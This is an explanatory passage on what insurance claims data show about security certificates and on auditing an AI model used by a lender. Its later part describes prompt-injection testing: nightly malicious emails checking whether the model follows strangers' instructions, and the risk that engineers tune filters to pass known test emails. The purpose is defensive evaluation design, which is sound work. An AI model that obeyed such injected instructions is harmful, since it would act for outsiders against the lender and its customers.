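Insurers have the most useful data on whether controls reduce harm, because they know which customers make claims. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to security questionnaires with their claims. Companies that had hardened their systems, for example by switching off unnecessary services, were five to six times less likely to have had an incident. Those that used multi-factor authentication were only about 1.4 times less likely. According to Marsh McLennan, a second login factor helps mainly when a company uses it for all sensitive access, so a company that answers "yes" on a questionnaire may still have a large gap in its protection.

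Cyber Essentials is a cheap certificate that covers five basic subjects, such as updates and access control. The UK government reports that organisations with its controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. The certificate may not account for all of the difference, because careful companies may be more likely to get certified.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 2% of careful companies and 20% of careless ones make a claim each year, whether or not they are certified. If 90% of certified companies are careful, their claim rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. If only 10% of uncertified companies are careful, theirs is 18.2%. The certified companies' claim rate would be 79% lower, even though certification did not cause the difference.

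Insurance may also distort the comparison. Small UK organisations that certify all their operations can receive cyber insurance with the certificate. Some may never claim because they forget they have it, or because their losses are too small to be worth reporting.

HITRUST's figures are even harder to interpret. It reported that 0.59% of its certified environments had a breach in 2024. That rate is low, but there is no matched group of uncertified environments to compare it with. It also describes HITRUST's general certificates, because the AI certification was only just becoming available.

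The controls may still work. There are good technical reasons why installing updates and removing unused services should prevent attacks, and the claims data also suggest that they do. To measure the effect, researchers could follow the same companies before and after certification, or a government could offer free certification to randomly chosen applicants and compare them with the rest. Researchers could also study suppliers that certified only because a public contract required it, since self-selection would affect those results less. No comparable claims data yet exist for ISO/IEC 42001, STAR for AI or AIUC-1, so buyers can't assume that the 92% figure applies to an AI certificate.

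### Yearly audits and continuous tests

An auditor who visits once a year can examine matters that change slowly and require judgement, such as who owns the assistant, whether the lender investigated its supplier, and whether managers acted on earlier findings. The auditor can also interview managers and find out that a control's named owner has left, which a test program can't do.

Continuous testing is better for anything that depends on the model's behaviour. The lender could send the assistant 50 malicious emails every night, in a copy of the system with invented customers, and learn by morning if an update had made it more likely to follow strangers' instructions. But the program repeats the attacks it has been given, so passing for 300 nights may show only that the assistant still resists last year's attacks. If the lender's engineers can see the test emails, they may also tune the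 filter to block those particular ones.

AIUC-1 combines the two approaches, and the standard changes every quarter to account for new attacks. Zeltser recommends asking for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A buyer should also ask what happens after a failed test, because quarterly results are of little use if the vendor can keep displaying its badge while it repairs the agent.

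The lender would benefit from an annual audit, a nightly test and another check whenever the supplier, the tools or the permissions change. Someone outside the engineering team should write new attacks for that check and keep them secret until the test. The lender should also watch the gateway's log, because a sudden rise in blocked messages would show that something had started making the assistant write to strangers, even if every scheduled test had passed.
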